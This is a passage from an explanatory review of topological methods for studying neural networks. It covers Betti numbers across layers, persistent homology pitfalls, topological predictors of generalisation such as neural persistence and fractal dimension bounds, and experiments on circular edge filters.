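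In shallow networks, the data's topological complexity fell mostly in the last layers, while in deep networks the decline was spread over more layers. Naitzat and colleagues infer that complicated data need many layers because each layer can simplify the data only a little. They also found that shallower networks were harder to train to the required accuracy.

### Handwritten digits and other real data

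The same group repeated the experiment on four real data sets: handwritten digits, radio signals from stars, measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, and electric currents from faulty motors. All the networks had ten layers of ten units, and their accuracy on new data was 95 to 98 per cent. The data for genuine banknotes ended as one piece with ReLU but as two with tanh.

For the digits, the networks had to distinguish zeros from the rest. The table gives the sum β0 + β1 + β2 for the zeros when the software joins points at most one, two or three links apart.

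| Activation and cut-off | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one link | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| tanh, one link | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 9 |
| ReLU, two links | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, two links | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| ReLU, three links | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, three links | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Naitzat and colleagues call the reduction unmistakable, which is true at the shortest cut-off. At the longest, there is nothing to reduce, and the tanh network makes the zeros slightly more complicated. They could choose the cut-off for the artificial data that reproduced its known topology, but they had no such check for the real data, whose topology isn't known.

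The ReLU figures also don't fit well with one of the paper's general conclusions, that the first layers mostly change geometry and the later ones mostly change topology. At the shortest cut-off, the first three layers remove 498 of the 525 features.

### Why do the numbers fall with tanh?

The tanh results are puzzling because the measured β0 in the ten-layer networks for the discs fell well before the last step. Only that step, which maps 15 numbers back to two, should be able to merge the discs. Tanh has a continuous inverse, and the affine maps between hidden layers almost always have one too, because almost every square weight matrix is invertible. The first layer maps two numbers to 15, and almost every such map also keeps different points apart. The nine separate discs should therefore remain nine separate pieces through all the hidden layers.

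Naitzat and colleagues argue that rounding can cause a tanh network to give different points the same representation. Mathematically, tanh never reaches 1, but a computer stores the result as exactly 1 once the input is large enough. By their formula, this happens above about 19 in double precision and about 3.5 in half precision. They suspect that this rounding also helps explain why networks perform well with low-precision arithmetic.

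Rounding of this kind can't explain the results for leaky ReLU, which never levels off. Leaky ReLU also has a continuous inverse, since multiplying a negative output by 5 recovers the input. By the topological argument, it should preserve the nine discs just as tanh does, but the measured numbers fell faster than with tanh.

In some tanh networks, the measured number of connected pieces (β0) rose from one layer to the next. A continuous map cannot split a connected piece, so β0 can never rise in exact arithmetic. This suggests that the increase came from the measurement.

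The method can record a change in distance as a change in topology. Suppose the data fill two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, with a sample point every 0.1. A continuous, invertible map leaves the first interval alone and slides the second to run from 1.05 to 2.05. There are still two pieces, but if the software links each point to its two nearest neighbours, it now links the point at 1 to the point at 1.05 and counts one piece.

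### Counting holes by gluing

ReLU networks can merge points, so the question for them is how much of the measured decline is topological. Beshkov (2025) proposed a way to find out in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*. His method starts from the input, whose topology must be known, and looks for points to which the network gives the same representation. It treats these points as glued together and counts the pieces and holes of the resulting shape, called a *quotient space*. Gluing the two ends of a string makes a loop, and gluing a point on one disc to a point on another makes the two discs one piece. Points that only come close to each other are not glued, so they don't change the counts.

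A ReLU network computes one affine function on each of its linear regions, so it can merge points only by flattening a region or by mapping two regions onto overlapping sets. Beshkov proved that flattening doesn't affect the Betti numbers if the part of the data inside each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The overlaps then determine the Betti numbers of the representations.

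To find an overlap, the method takes a data point p in one region and checks whether another region contains a point x with the same representation. The second region is defined by linear inequalities, and the condition on x is a linear equation, so standard linear programming software can do this check. For example, the function |x| equals −x for negative x and x for positive x. For p = 0.8, the software solves −x = 0.8 over the negative numbers and finds x = −0.8. If the data consist of two intervals, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, every point in one has a partner in the other, so the function merges them into a single piece.

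Beshkov first tested the method on networks trained to draw curves. In one case, the ends of a curve came close without touching. Persistent homology wrongly detected a loop, but the gluing method did not.

He then repeated the experiments on the discs, rings and shells with 7,500 to 8,000 points each. The original method gave the same rapid decline in Betti numbers that Naitzat and colleagues had found, but with the gluing method the numbers fell more slowly in all three data sets. He concluded that the earlier calculations had probably described geometric rather than topological features, and that real topological change happens much more gradually. In another experiment, on nested spheres, he examined one network layer by layer and found no overlaps between regions until the last layer.

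### How far to trust the slower decline

The convexity condition is strict. Beshkov expects it to hold in large networks, because their linear regions are small, and reports that it held in his simulations. But an arc of a circle is never convex, however short it is, so the condition can hold only approximately for curved lines and surfaces. It is more reasonable for solid shapes such as the discs, where most small regions lie wholly inside the data. Beshkov also found that the networks rarely flattened a region in the repeated experiments.

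The method can understate or overstate the speed of the decline. It considers only regions that contain at least one data point, so it can miss points that the network merges elsewhere. To save time, it also skips pairs of regions that lie further apart than a set distance. Both shortcuts make the decline look slower than it is. The software also accepts any point x in the second region, even one that could never occur in the data, and the resulting false gluings can make the decline look faster. The size of these errors in the repeated experiments is unknown, so the exact curves are less certain than the finding that persistent homology can treat nearby points as touching when they are not.

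The method also requires a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of data points, and the regions become difficult to describe when the input has many dimensions. Beshkov had to use fewer points than Naitzat and colleagues for two of these data sets, even though the data were three-dimensional and the networks were at most 15 units wide. For current image or language models, researchers still have to rely on distances between representations.

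### Image networks that do not simplify steadily

In 2021, Matthew Wheeler, Jose Bouza and Peter Bubenik had questioned the steady decline. They turned the barcode at each layer into a *persistence landscape*, which represents every interval as a tent half as high as the interval is long. The loop in the earlier example of six points on a circle, which lasts from 0.64 to 1, becomes a tent of height 0.18. Long-lived features therefore count for more, and nobody has to choose a single cut-off. Their results contradicted those of Naitzat and colleagues, according to the 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*. In Magai and Ayzenberg's summary, the finding shows that the topology does not always become simpler.

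In their own experiments, Magai and Ayzenberg found simplification in convolutional networks, which are designed for images. They added up how long all the pieces lasted, rather than counting features. This sum equals the total length of the shortest tree of straight lines that connects all the points. For photographs of a single class from CIFAR-10, it began to fall in the first blocks of a ResNet but only around the middle of two other designs. If every point moves halfway towards the centre of the cloud, the sum halves, although the topology is the same. The decline may therefore show only that training pulls the images of each class closer together.

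In his master's thesis, *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, Świder (2024) compared four image networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. He normalised every representation before measuring distances to reduce the effect of scale. In two ResNets, the number of loops and cavities increased towards the end of the network, most sharply in the last of four stages. In an image transformer, the number of loops rose over the first blocks, stayed at around 500, then fell to around 300 in the last block measured.

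These figures include every interval in the barcode, and most of the loops and cavities disappeared soon after they formed. In samples of 500 images, many may reflect accidental gaps between points, so the figures don't show that a class of photographs has hundreds of real holes. Świder also trained the transformer differently from the other networks, starting with an existing model trained on different images. The increase in the ResNets is evidence against a steady fall in every measure of complexity, but not strong evidence that these networks create holes.

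Świder also tested the effect of sample size. In VGG19, an older convolutional network, using 100 images of a class instead of 500 changed the typical scale at which cavities appeared. The change was larger than the difference between training images and new ones. A comparison between two layers or two networks can therefore be misleading if the samples differ in size.

### Networks that can run in reverse

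An ordinary classifier can discard any detail that doesn't affect the label. A *predictive coding network* has to keep more, because it can also run in reverse to produce an input from a label. Its layers repeatedly adjust their values to reduce the differences between each layer's predictions and its neighbour's values.

Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, trained such networks on the nine discs to at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. They measured where simplification happens by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by the drop in β0 at each layer. If β0 goes from 9 at the input to 9, 5 and 1 in the next three layers, half of the drop happens at layer 2 and half at layer 3, so the average is 2.5. By this measure, the predictive coding networks simplified the discs 3.6 layers later, on average, than ordinary networks of the same size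 and accuracy, which is a large difference because all the networks had only eight hidden layers.

Among the predictive coding networks, designs that simplified later also reconstructed inputs better, with a correlation of −0.58 between lateness and reconstruction error. Shaw and colleagues suggest that merging pieces early destroys information needed for reconstruction. But larger networks also simplified later, with rank correlations between size and lateness of 0.72 to 0.79 depending on the activation function, and size may improve reconstruction for other reasons. Separating the effects of size and lateness would require comparing networks of equal size that simplify at different depths.

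The measurements have the same weakness as the original ones, since Shaw and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour graph and a fixed cut-off. Their average treats every drop as permanent, so it ignores any later rise. They regard a steady decline in one design as a sign of genuine topological change rather than compression followed by expansion, but pieces that draw a little closer at every layer would also produce a steady decline. On handwritten digits, they tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 and concentrated on 0.2 and 0.3. Below that range the cloud stayed fragmented through most layers, and above it nearly everything joined up at once.

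### Unfamiliar inputs

A network that has learned to simplify one kind of data may fail to simplify another. Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one ResNet18 on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10. For unfamiliar inputs, they used images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, and from CIFAR-100. They drew 150 images at a time, computed the barcode of the images' representations in the layer before the output, and repeated this 50,000 times. The table gives the range that contained 95 per cent of the average lifetimes of separate pieces.

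| Network trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.000–1.118 | 0.996–1.113 | 1.303–1.460 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.452–1.586 | 1.529–1.719 | 2.272–2.460 |

The unfamiliar images were clearly separate from the others in both cases, but the longest lifetimes overlapped, as did the results for loops. Datta and colleagues conclude that networks are poor at simplifying the topology of unfamiliar inputs, and propose using the average lifetime to detect such inputs.

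This is a promising way to recognise unfamiliar data, though it needs a batch of images rather than a single one. The topological interpretation is doubtful. The average lifetime of the pieces is the length of the shortest connecting tree divided by its number of links, so it measures how far apart neighbouring points are. The result shows that unfamiliar images are more spread out, and a simpler measure of spread might detect them just as well. CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so part of the spread may come from greater variety. And because Datta and colleagues measured only one layer, they could not observe whether the network had simplified the data before that layer.

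### Does a network need to simplify its data?

A classifier can succeed without reducing any Betti number of a class. In Olah's smallest example, where two ReLU units bend a line into an L, a straight cut separates the classes even though class B is still in two pieces, one on each arm. A network could also move all nine discs to one side of a plane without merging them. It must unlink linked rings to separate them, as the theorem about linking numbers requires, but with a fourth dimension it can do so while leaving them as rings.

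The Betti numbers of a class also do not depend on where the other class lies. A class made of nine discs has the same Betti numbers whether the other class surrounds the discs or lies far away, though the first arrangement is much harder to classify. Falling Betti numbers therefore do not measure progress in separating the classes.

The experiments also do not show that faster simplification makes a network more accurate. Naitzat and colleagues kept only networks that had learned the artificial tasks almost perfectly, so they could not compare them with networks that had failed. Their tanh networks simplified the data more slowly than their ReLU networks but met the same standard of accuracy. The predictive coding networks were also as accurate as ordinary ones, although they simplified the data several layers later. Faster simplification might still make training easier, but comparing ReLU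 with tanh cannot isolate the effect of topology, because changing the activation function also changes the gradients used in training.

Simplification may instead be a by-product of how engineers train classifiers. The usual loss function keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, even after it classifies every training example correctly. Beshkov points to a well-known consequence called *neural collapse*, in which the representations of each class shrink towards a single point in the last layers. A set of points that shrinks to a single point loses all its holes, even if the classes were already separable.

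## Measurements that predict how well a network generalises

Researchers have trained many networks of differing quality and calculated one number for each that summarises a shape, to find out whether simpler shapes go with better performance. They then check whether this number correlates with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. A network that labels 99 per cent of its training photographs correctly and 80 per cent of new ones has a gap of 19 percentage points. If the correlation is strong, an engineer can use the number to estimate the gap without labelled test images, but the correlation doesn't show that the shape explains the gap.

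### How a strong correlation can mislead

The networks in such a study have to differ, so researchers usually vary training settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. In the following invented example, an engineer trains twelve networks with the same architecture on the same data, four at each of three learning rates. S is any summary that is larger for more complicated shapes.

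| Learning rate | S of the four networks | Their gaps (percentage points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5, 5.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 5, 7, 5, 7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0 |

Across all twelve networks, the correlation between S and the gap is 0.91. At any one learning rate it is exactly zero, because the two networks with the higher S have the same gaps as the two with the lower S. A higher learning rate lowers both S and the gap, and this alone produces the overall correlation.

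S is still a good predictor. A straight line fitted to the twelve networks predicts the gap with a typical error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.4 for always guessing the average gap of 6. Along this line, the gap is 1.8 points smaller for each decrease of 1 in S. But lowering S while keeping the learning rate fixed would probably not shrink the gap, because S predicts the gap here without causing it.

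Comparing networks with the same learning rate is therefore a useful check. If the learning rate affected the gap by changing S, then among networks with the same learning rate, those with a lower S should also have smaller gaps. But the check can miss a real effect if S hardly varies at a fixed learning rate or if the measurements are noisy. A correlation that remains may also come from another common cause, such as the random starting point.

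### Units that respond together

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020) made the boldest claim for shape as a predictor in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*. They passed the training images through an image network and recorded the average output of each filter, a group of units that looks for the same small pattern everywhere in the image. They treated the filters as points whose distances depend on how strongly their outputs correlate, and used persistent homology to find the holes in this cloud. They then summarised the barcode by the average length of its intervals, called the *life*, and their average midpoint, called the *midlife*. A loop that lasts from 0.64 to 1, as in the earlier example of six points on a circle, has a life of 0.36 and a midlife of 0.82.

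Across several image tasks, the average correlation with the gap was −0.76 for life and 0.82 for midlife, so networks with longer-lived holes tended to overfit less. Rabiza reports the link with life correctly but adds in a footnote that more holes suggest overfitting, which can give the opposite impression. The number of holes is a different quantity from how long they last, and Corneanu and colleagues did not use it in their predictions. The meaning of midlife is less clear. Their text describes linking the most strongly correlated filters, but their printed formulas use the correlation itself as the distance, which would link the least correlated filters first.

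They predicted a network's test performance by fitting the gap between training and test performance as a linear function of life and midlife, then subtracting the fitted gap from the training performance. When they left out one trained network at a time and predicted its performance from the others, the average error was 8.45 percentage points for recognising objects, 5.52 for recognising facial muscle movements and 4.60 for labelling every pixel of a scene. When they left out a whole data set, which is closer to how an engineer would use the method, the average errors ranged from 3 to 22 points, depending on the network and the data.

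An ordinary test on labelled data is much more accurate than Corneanu and colleagues' method, although they describe the two as equally accurate. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 80 per cent is 0.4 points. Their method also needs some test data, because fitting the line requires networks whose test performance is already known. In these experiments, the training procedure used test data too, lowering the learning rate whenever test performance stopped improving.

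This study could have the same problem as the invented example. To obtain a wide range of gaps, Corneanu and colleagues used three learning rates and trained each network on all, half or 30 per cent of the available training data. Networks trained on fewer examples usually have larger gaps. If their filters also correlate differently, the amount of data could produce the whole correlation between the topological measurements and the gap. The published error tables pool these settings and don't compare the topological predictions with predictions from the amount of data alone.

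Other studies measure the shape of the representations. Alessio Ansuini and colleagues reported in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019) that the estimated dimension of the representations rises and then falls across the layers, and that its value in the last hidden layer predicts accuracy on new images. Schulte and Rügamer argue that such estimates don't measure the true dimension. If they are right, the estimates may still predict accuracy, but the spread of variance is a better candidate for an explanation than dimension.

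High dimensions are also hard to estimate. Magai and Ayzenberg tested four methods on artificial images generated from a chosen number of freely varying values. The true dimension can't exceed that number. The estimates ranged from 9 to 11 for images generated from 8 values, and from 14 to 47 for 96 values.

*Deep Learning as Ricci Flow* (2024), by Anthony Baptista and colleagues, measures how closely the changes that a network's layers make to the data resemble Ricci flow, a geometric process that gradually evens out the curvature of a surface. Across more than 1,500 classifiers, those with a closer resemblance tended to be more accurate. This held regardless of width, depth or data set, so none of these explains the correlation. However, to classify well, a network has to pull the members of each class together and push the classes apart, which changes the distances on which the measure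 depends. The resemblance to Ricci flow may therefore be another sign that the network has separated the classes, rather than the reason it could do so.

### The weights as a graph

The connections between two layers form a graph, with a weight on each connection. In *Neural Persistence* (2018), Rieck and colleagues proposed a summary of this graph that requires no data at all. It ignores the signs of the weights and divides each by the largest in the network, so that all lie between 0 and 1. It then adds the connections one by one, strongest first, and records the weight w of every connection that joins two previously separate pieces. The *neural persistence* of the layer is

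√(1 + Σ(1 − w)²),

where the sum runs over the recorded weights. For the whole network, it is the average over the layers, after dividing each layer's value by the largest possible one.

For example, a layer might have two incoming and two outgoing units, with connections of strength 1 and 0.2 from the first incoming unit and 0.6 and 0.1 from the second. When the connections are added from strongest to weakest, the first three each join separate pieces, and the 0.1 connection links units that are already in one piece. The neural persistence is √(1 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.64), or about 1.34. Rieck and colleagues used the measure to decide when to stop training, which engineers usually decide from the error on held-out data.

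In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) proved bounds showing that neural persistence depends mainly on the strongest connection of each unit. The variance of the weights therefore has a large influence on it, and so does the concentration of large weights on a few units. Such concentration raises neural persistence because weaker connections have to join the remaining units.

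To separate the effects of variance and concentration, Girrbach and colleagues shuffled the weights within a layer, which preserves the variance but destroys any concentration. They trained 20 linear classifiers, which have only one layer, and 480 deeper networks on each of three image collections. Shuffling changed the neural persistence of the linear classifiers, so the placement of their weights affected it. Even so, the logarithm of the variance accounted for about 99 per cent of the differences in neural persistence between classifiers trained on the same images. In the later layers of deep networks, they found no relevant concentration, so neural persistence there is roughly equivalent to the variance.

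Neural persistence may still be a good signal for when to stop training, since the variance of the weights can carry useful information. But before researchers can explain generalisation in deep networks by the topology of the weights, they would first have to show that the topology predicts something the variance doesn't. Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement that follows strong paths through the whole network and depends less on the variance. They used it to detect corrupted images, not to explain why networks generalise.

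*Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) measures how much the persistent homology of the network's graph changes between one saved state and the next during training, and reports that this change correlates with accuracy on held-out data. Training time is an obvious common cause, because a network becomes more accurate and changes more slowly as it trains. Almost any measure of change between saved states could therefore correlate with accuracy, including the plain distance between the two sets of weights.

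In *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks*, Stier and Granitzer (2019) turned random graphs into networks and tried to predict each network's performance from the structure of its graph. According to Rabiza, they trained 10,000 such networks on handwritten digits. Networks tended to be more accurate when their units varied more in *eccentricity*, the number of connections on the shortest route from a unit to the unit farthest from it.

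Rabiza suggests that a high variance helps because it means a network has both short paths, which make training easier, and long paths, which allow more steps of processing. He therefore argues that reducing the variance would probably reduce accuracy. The argument is plausible, but the networks also differed greatly in size, with 50 to 500 units and 97 to 4,365 connections, and size could affect both the accuracy and the eccentricities. Rewiring a network while keeping its numbers of units and connections fixed would be a more direct test. A later paper, *Experiments on Properties of Hidden Structures of Sparse Neural Networks* (2021), also reports good predictions from structure but warns that a skewed sample of networks may explain them. If some networks in a sample fail completely, a method can score well just by telling these apart from the rest.

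### The trail that training leaves

Even after the loss has become low, the randomness of the batches keeps changing the parameters, so the last part of training leaves a trail of points in parameter space. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, proposed that a network generalises better if this trail has a low *fractal dimension*. Fractal dimension extends ordinary dimension to irregular sets and need not be a whole number.

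They estimated the dimension from the length of the shortest tree connecting k random points of the trail, which is also the total lifetime of the separate pieces. If the points filled a square, quadrupling their number would make the tree about twice as long. In a set of dimension d, the length grows roughly like k to the power (d − 1)/d. A plot of the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of k therefore has slope m = (d − 1)/d, which gives d = 1/(1 − m). For the square, m = 1/2 and d = 2.

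This measure differs from the others in having a theorem behind it. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and B and changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. For a large enough number n of training examples, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data is then, at every point of the trail, at most

2B √( [ (d + 1) log²(nL²) + log(7M/γ) ] / n )

with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who asks why a network with millions of parameters doesn't overfit could therefore answer that its training explores only a set of low dimension.

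The weak point is M, which measures how strongly the trail depends on the training examples. M would be 1 if the trail and the examples were independent, but training is meant to make the parameters depend on the data. With B = L = 1, d = 2 and n = 50,000, the bound is about 0.17 if M is small. If log M were 10,000, the bound would rise to 0.91, which is of little use because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. Nobody has measured M for a real network, so the formula alone doesn't establish that the gap is small because the dimension is low.

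Birdal and colleagues trained several kinds of image networks at various learning rates and batch sizes. For AlexNet, an older image network, trained on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between dimension and gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128. A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities put the networks in the same order. Holding the batch size fixed rules it out as a common cause of both, but the learning rate still varied, and it directly affects how far apart the points of the trail lie.

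### The same trail at a fixed learning rate

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They trained networks at 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size and recorded another 5,000 steps after each had converged. They measured distances along the trail both directly between the parameters and by the average difference in loss on the training examples. The second version comes from Benjamin Dupuis and colleagues, whose theorem needs fewer assumptions. For comparison, Tan and colleagues included two much simpler quantities, the overall size of the final weights and the learning rate divided by the batch size. The table gives the rank correlations with the gap.

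| Network and data | Dimension, direct | Dimension, loss-based | Size of weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, digits | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, digits | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

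In every row, the size of the weights predicts the gap better than either dimension. But weight size can't be a general explanation either, because networks with larger weights have a larger gap on house prices and a smaller one on images. On the three image tasks, the ratio in the last column also predicts the gap better than either dimension, even though it is a setting an engineer chooses before training, not a measurement of the network.

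Tan and colleagues then analysed each batch size separately and removed the part of the correlation that the learning rate could explain. For the five-layer network on digits, the remaining correlation with the direct dimension was 0.63 at the smallest batch size but between −0.08 and 0.22 at the other five, much as in the invented example. For the seven-layer network, the remaining correlation fell from 0.81 at the smallest batch size to 0.19 at the largest.

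The loss-based dimension kept a significant correlation in more cases, so Tan and colleagues suggest it may be the better measure. For house prices, however, seven of the eight significant correlations that remained were negative. In those seven cases, a higher dimension went with a smaller gap at a given learning rate, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

A further test checked whether dimension and gap were related at all among networks with the same learning rate and batch size. On digits, 20 of 24 tests showed no significant relation, but most tests on house prices did show one. The test sometimes disagreed with the correlation analysis. For the seven-layer network at the smallest batch size, the correlation of 0.81 was significant, but the test detected no relation. A test on a few dozen networks can miss a real relation, so the results for digits weaken the case for fractal dimension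 but don't settle it.

In the most damaging experiment, Tan and colleagues deliberately produced networks that generalise badly. They first trained networks on random labels until the networks had memorised them, then continued with the correct labels. These networks had larger gaps than networks with an ordinary random start. But for the five-layer network on digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, their trails had a lower dimension, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. For AlexNet, the dimension was higher, and Tan and colleagues found no pattern that would explain the difference. When they varied the width of a network instead, neither version of the dimension followed the gap.

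These failures are consistent with the theorems, which only give an upper limit on the gap. If one network's gap can be at most 0.2 and another's at most 0.3, the first may still have the larger gap. Tan and colleagues suspect that the data-dependence term, which contains M in the formula above, sometimes outweighs the dimension. If so, the dimension doesn't explain why one network generalises better than another in those cases, though a low dimension may still help keep all the gaps below some limit.

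### Newer bounds

Recent theoretical work has concentrated on that second term. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most bounds of this kind have the same form. With a probability of at least 1 − ζ, the largest gap along the trail is at most about

√( [ complexity of the trail + dependence on the data + log(1/ζ) ] / n ).

They also explain why the parameter settings visited during training matter. A bound that covers a set of settings chosen without looking at the data has to include some that merely memorise noise. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that such bounds are useless for deep networks. Considering only the visited settings avoids this problem, but these settings depend on the data, which the second term has to account for.

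Several shape summaries can serve as the complexity term, including the fractal dimension, the length of the shortest tree, and the *magnitude*, which roughly counts the clearly distinct points in a set. For two points at distance r, the magnitude is 2/(1 + e^(−r)), which is close to 1 when the points nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart. Researchers can calculate these summaries from a recorded trail, but according to Leroux and colleagues, they can't do the same for the dependence term with the training methods engineers use.

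*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) removes the dependence term by assuming that training is stable, meaning that replacing a few training examples changes the losses along the trail only slightly. The resulting bound shrinks more slowly as the number of examples grows. This is still an advance, because the earlier term could be infinite. But the explanation now depends on stability as well as shape, and someone would have to show that a given network's training is stable enough.

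*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the measurements to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The topological summaries correlated very well with the gap. The paper concludes that the topology of the trail affects the error, but it also reports that the length of the tree behaves very similarly to bounds based on the size of the gradients. Larger gradients generally produce larger steps, which spread out the points and lengthen the tree, so gradient size alone could explain the correlation.

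Bounds for the largest models remain untested. *Emergent Low-Dimensional Topological Dynamics Dictate Generalization and Escape Mechanics* (2026) proposes one for networks with billions of parameters by projecting the parameters onto at most 12 directions. The bound depends on the longest lifetime of any topological feature and the largest Betti number in that space. According to the paper, these quantities can't be computed for networks of that size, so nobody can check the bound on the networks it is meant for.

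### When a predictor is good enough

Two large comparisons, both from 2020, changed how researchers judge such measures. Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, systematically varying the training settings, and compared more than 40 measures. They calculated overall correlations, as well as how closely each measure follows the generalisation gap when only one setting changes, and averaged the latter results. Several measures that had seemed well supported did badly. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages can hide failures. They proposed judging a measure by the conditions in which it does worst, because a theory of generalisation should hold under every setting it covers.

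By this standard, the fractal dimension of the trail fails as a general explanation, because it ranks the gaps in the wrong order for networks that start from memorised random labels. A related idea did poorly in an open competition that Jiang, Dziugaite and others organised the same year. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020) describes an entry that compared the complexity of the boundary between the classes with the complexity of the data, and reports that the method could not compete with the best entries and that its results varied widely.

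A predictor can be useful without meeting this standard. For example, a hospital with only a few hundred labelled scans may need nearly all of them for training. If a shape summary has reliably ranked similar networks in the past, the hospital can use it to choose among candidates or decide when to stop training. This works even if the learning rate is behind the correlation, as long as the new networks differ in the same ways as the old ones. The prediction becomes unreliable when they differ in other ways. In the invented example, S doesn't help an engineer choose the best of her four networks if she trains them all at a learning rate of 0.01. Simpler predictors are also worth trying first, because the size of the weights takes a moment to calculate, whereas the loss-based dimension took up most of the computing time in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

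A correlation can also suggest which property to change. Birdal and colleagues added the estimated dimension of the last few dozen training steps to the loss of a small image network, so that training would keep it low. Over ten trials at each of several learning rates, this penalty raised accuracy on new images, most clearly where the network trained badly without it. They compared networks with and without the penalty at the same learning rate, so a difference in learning rate can't explain the improvement. But the penalty moves the current parameters relative to the previous ones, so it changes the size and direction of the steps as well as the dimension. Either the change in the steps or the change in dimension could have improved accuracy.

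## Experiments that change the shape and watch the behaviour

Most experiments that alter a shape also change something else, as Birdal and colleagues' penalty did. These experiments still provide stronger evidence than correlations, because the experimenter can change the shape while keeping the learning rate and other possible common causes fixed.

A shape depends on many numbers at once, so changing one feature of it can change others. Suppose a network represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle, and an experimenter wants to know whether the hole in the middle matters. She can remove the hole by cutting the circle between December and January and straightening it into a line. But this also moves December and January, which were neighbours, farther apart than any other two months, and the points now vary along one direction instead of two. Any of these changes could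 affect the network's answers. Squeezing the circle into a thin ellipse helps to separate their effects, because it changes the distances but keeps the hole. If the ellipse harms the answers as much as the line does, the changed distances are probably the cause.

The later layers also complicate these experiments, because they were trained on representations in their original positions. A large displacement can move a representation to a part of the space that no ordinary input reaches. Errors there may only show that the later layers were not trained on such points.

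### A circle of edge filters

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels has nine weights, so it is a point in nine-dimensional space. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained 100 small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and pooled their 6,400 first-layer filters. They subtracted each filter's average, scaled all filters to the same size and kept the 30 per cent in the most crowded parts of the space. These points lay close to a circle, and persistent homology detected one long-lived loop. Each filter on the circle detects an edge between light and dark, and the direction of the edge makes one full turn over one trip around the circle.

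To find out whether the circle is useful, they trained the same architecture on MNIST in three ways and tested each network on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos.

| First-layer filters | Accuracy on house numbers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Fixed to evenly spaced points on the circle | 28 |
| Fixed at random | 12 |
| Left free to learn | 11 |

Each figure is the average of three runs. All the networks classified about 99 per cent of the handwritten digits correctly, so the difference appeared only on the unfamiliar images. With ten digits, random guessing would give about 10 per cent.

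In this setting, building in the circle was enough to improve transfer from one collection to the other. This doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because, as Rabiza points out, nobody removed it from networks that had learned it. But a first-layer circle seems unnecessary for ordinary accuracy. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found no significant one in networks trained on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, although these networks classified about 77 per cent of new photographs correctly.

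It's also unclear whether the circle helped because of its shape. The networks that were free to learn their filters form the same circle among the most common ones, which is how Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson discovered it, yet they transferred no better than networks with random filters. Unlike the learned circle, the fixed one was evenly spaced and had no stray filters around it. It also consisted entirely of edge detectors, unlike the random filters. A better control would apply a single random rotation of the nine-dimensional space to all the filters on the circle. This would preserve the hole and every distance, but the filters would no longer detect edges. If accuracy then fell to 12 per cent, the improvement would be due to the edges rather than the circle.

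In another experiment, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson let the network learn its own filters but supplied the responses of 64 circle filters as extra input. Training became about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN. Filters from a more complicated surface, which contains the circle and two others, helped less than the circle filters but more than random ones. Here too, the filters differ in what they detect as well as in the shape they form.

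### Adding numbers on a circle

A shape can explain how a network computes its answer only if some part of the network uses it. Researchers often study this with addition modulo n, where the result starts again from 0 when it reaches n, like hours on a clock. For example, 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12.

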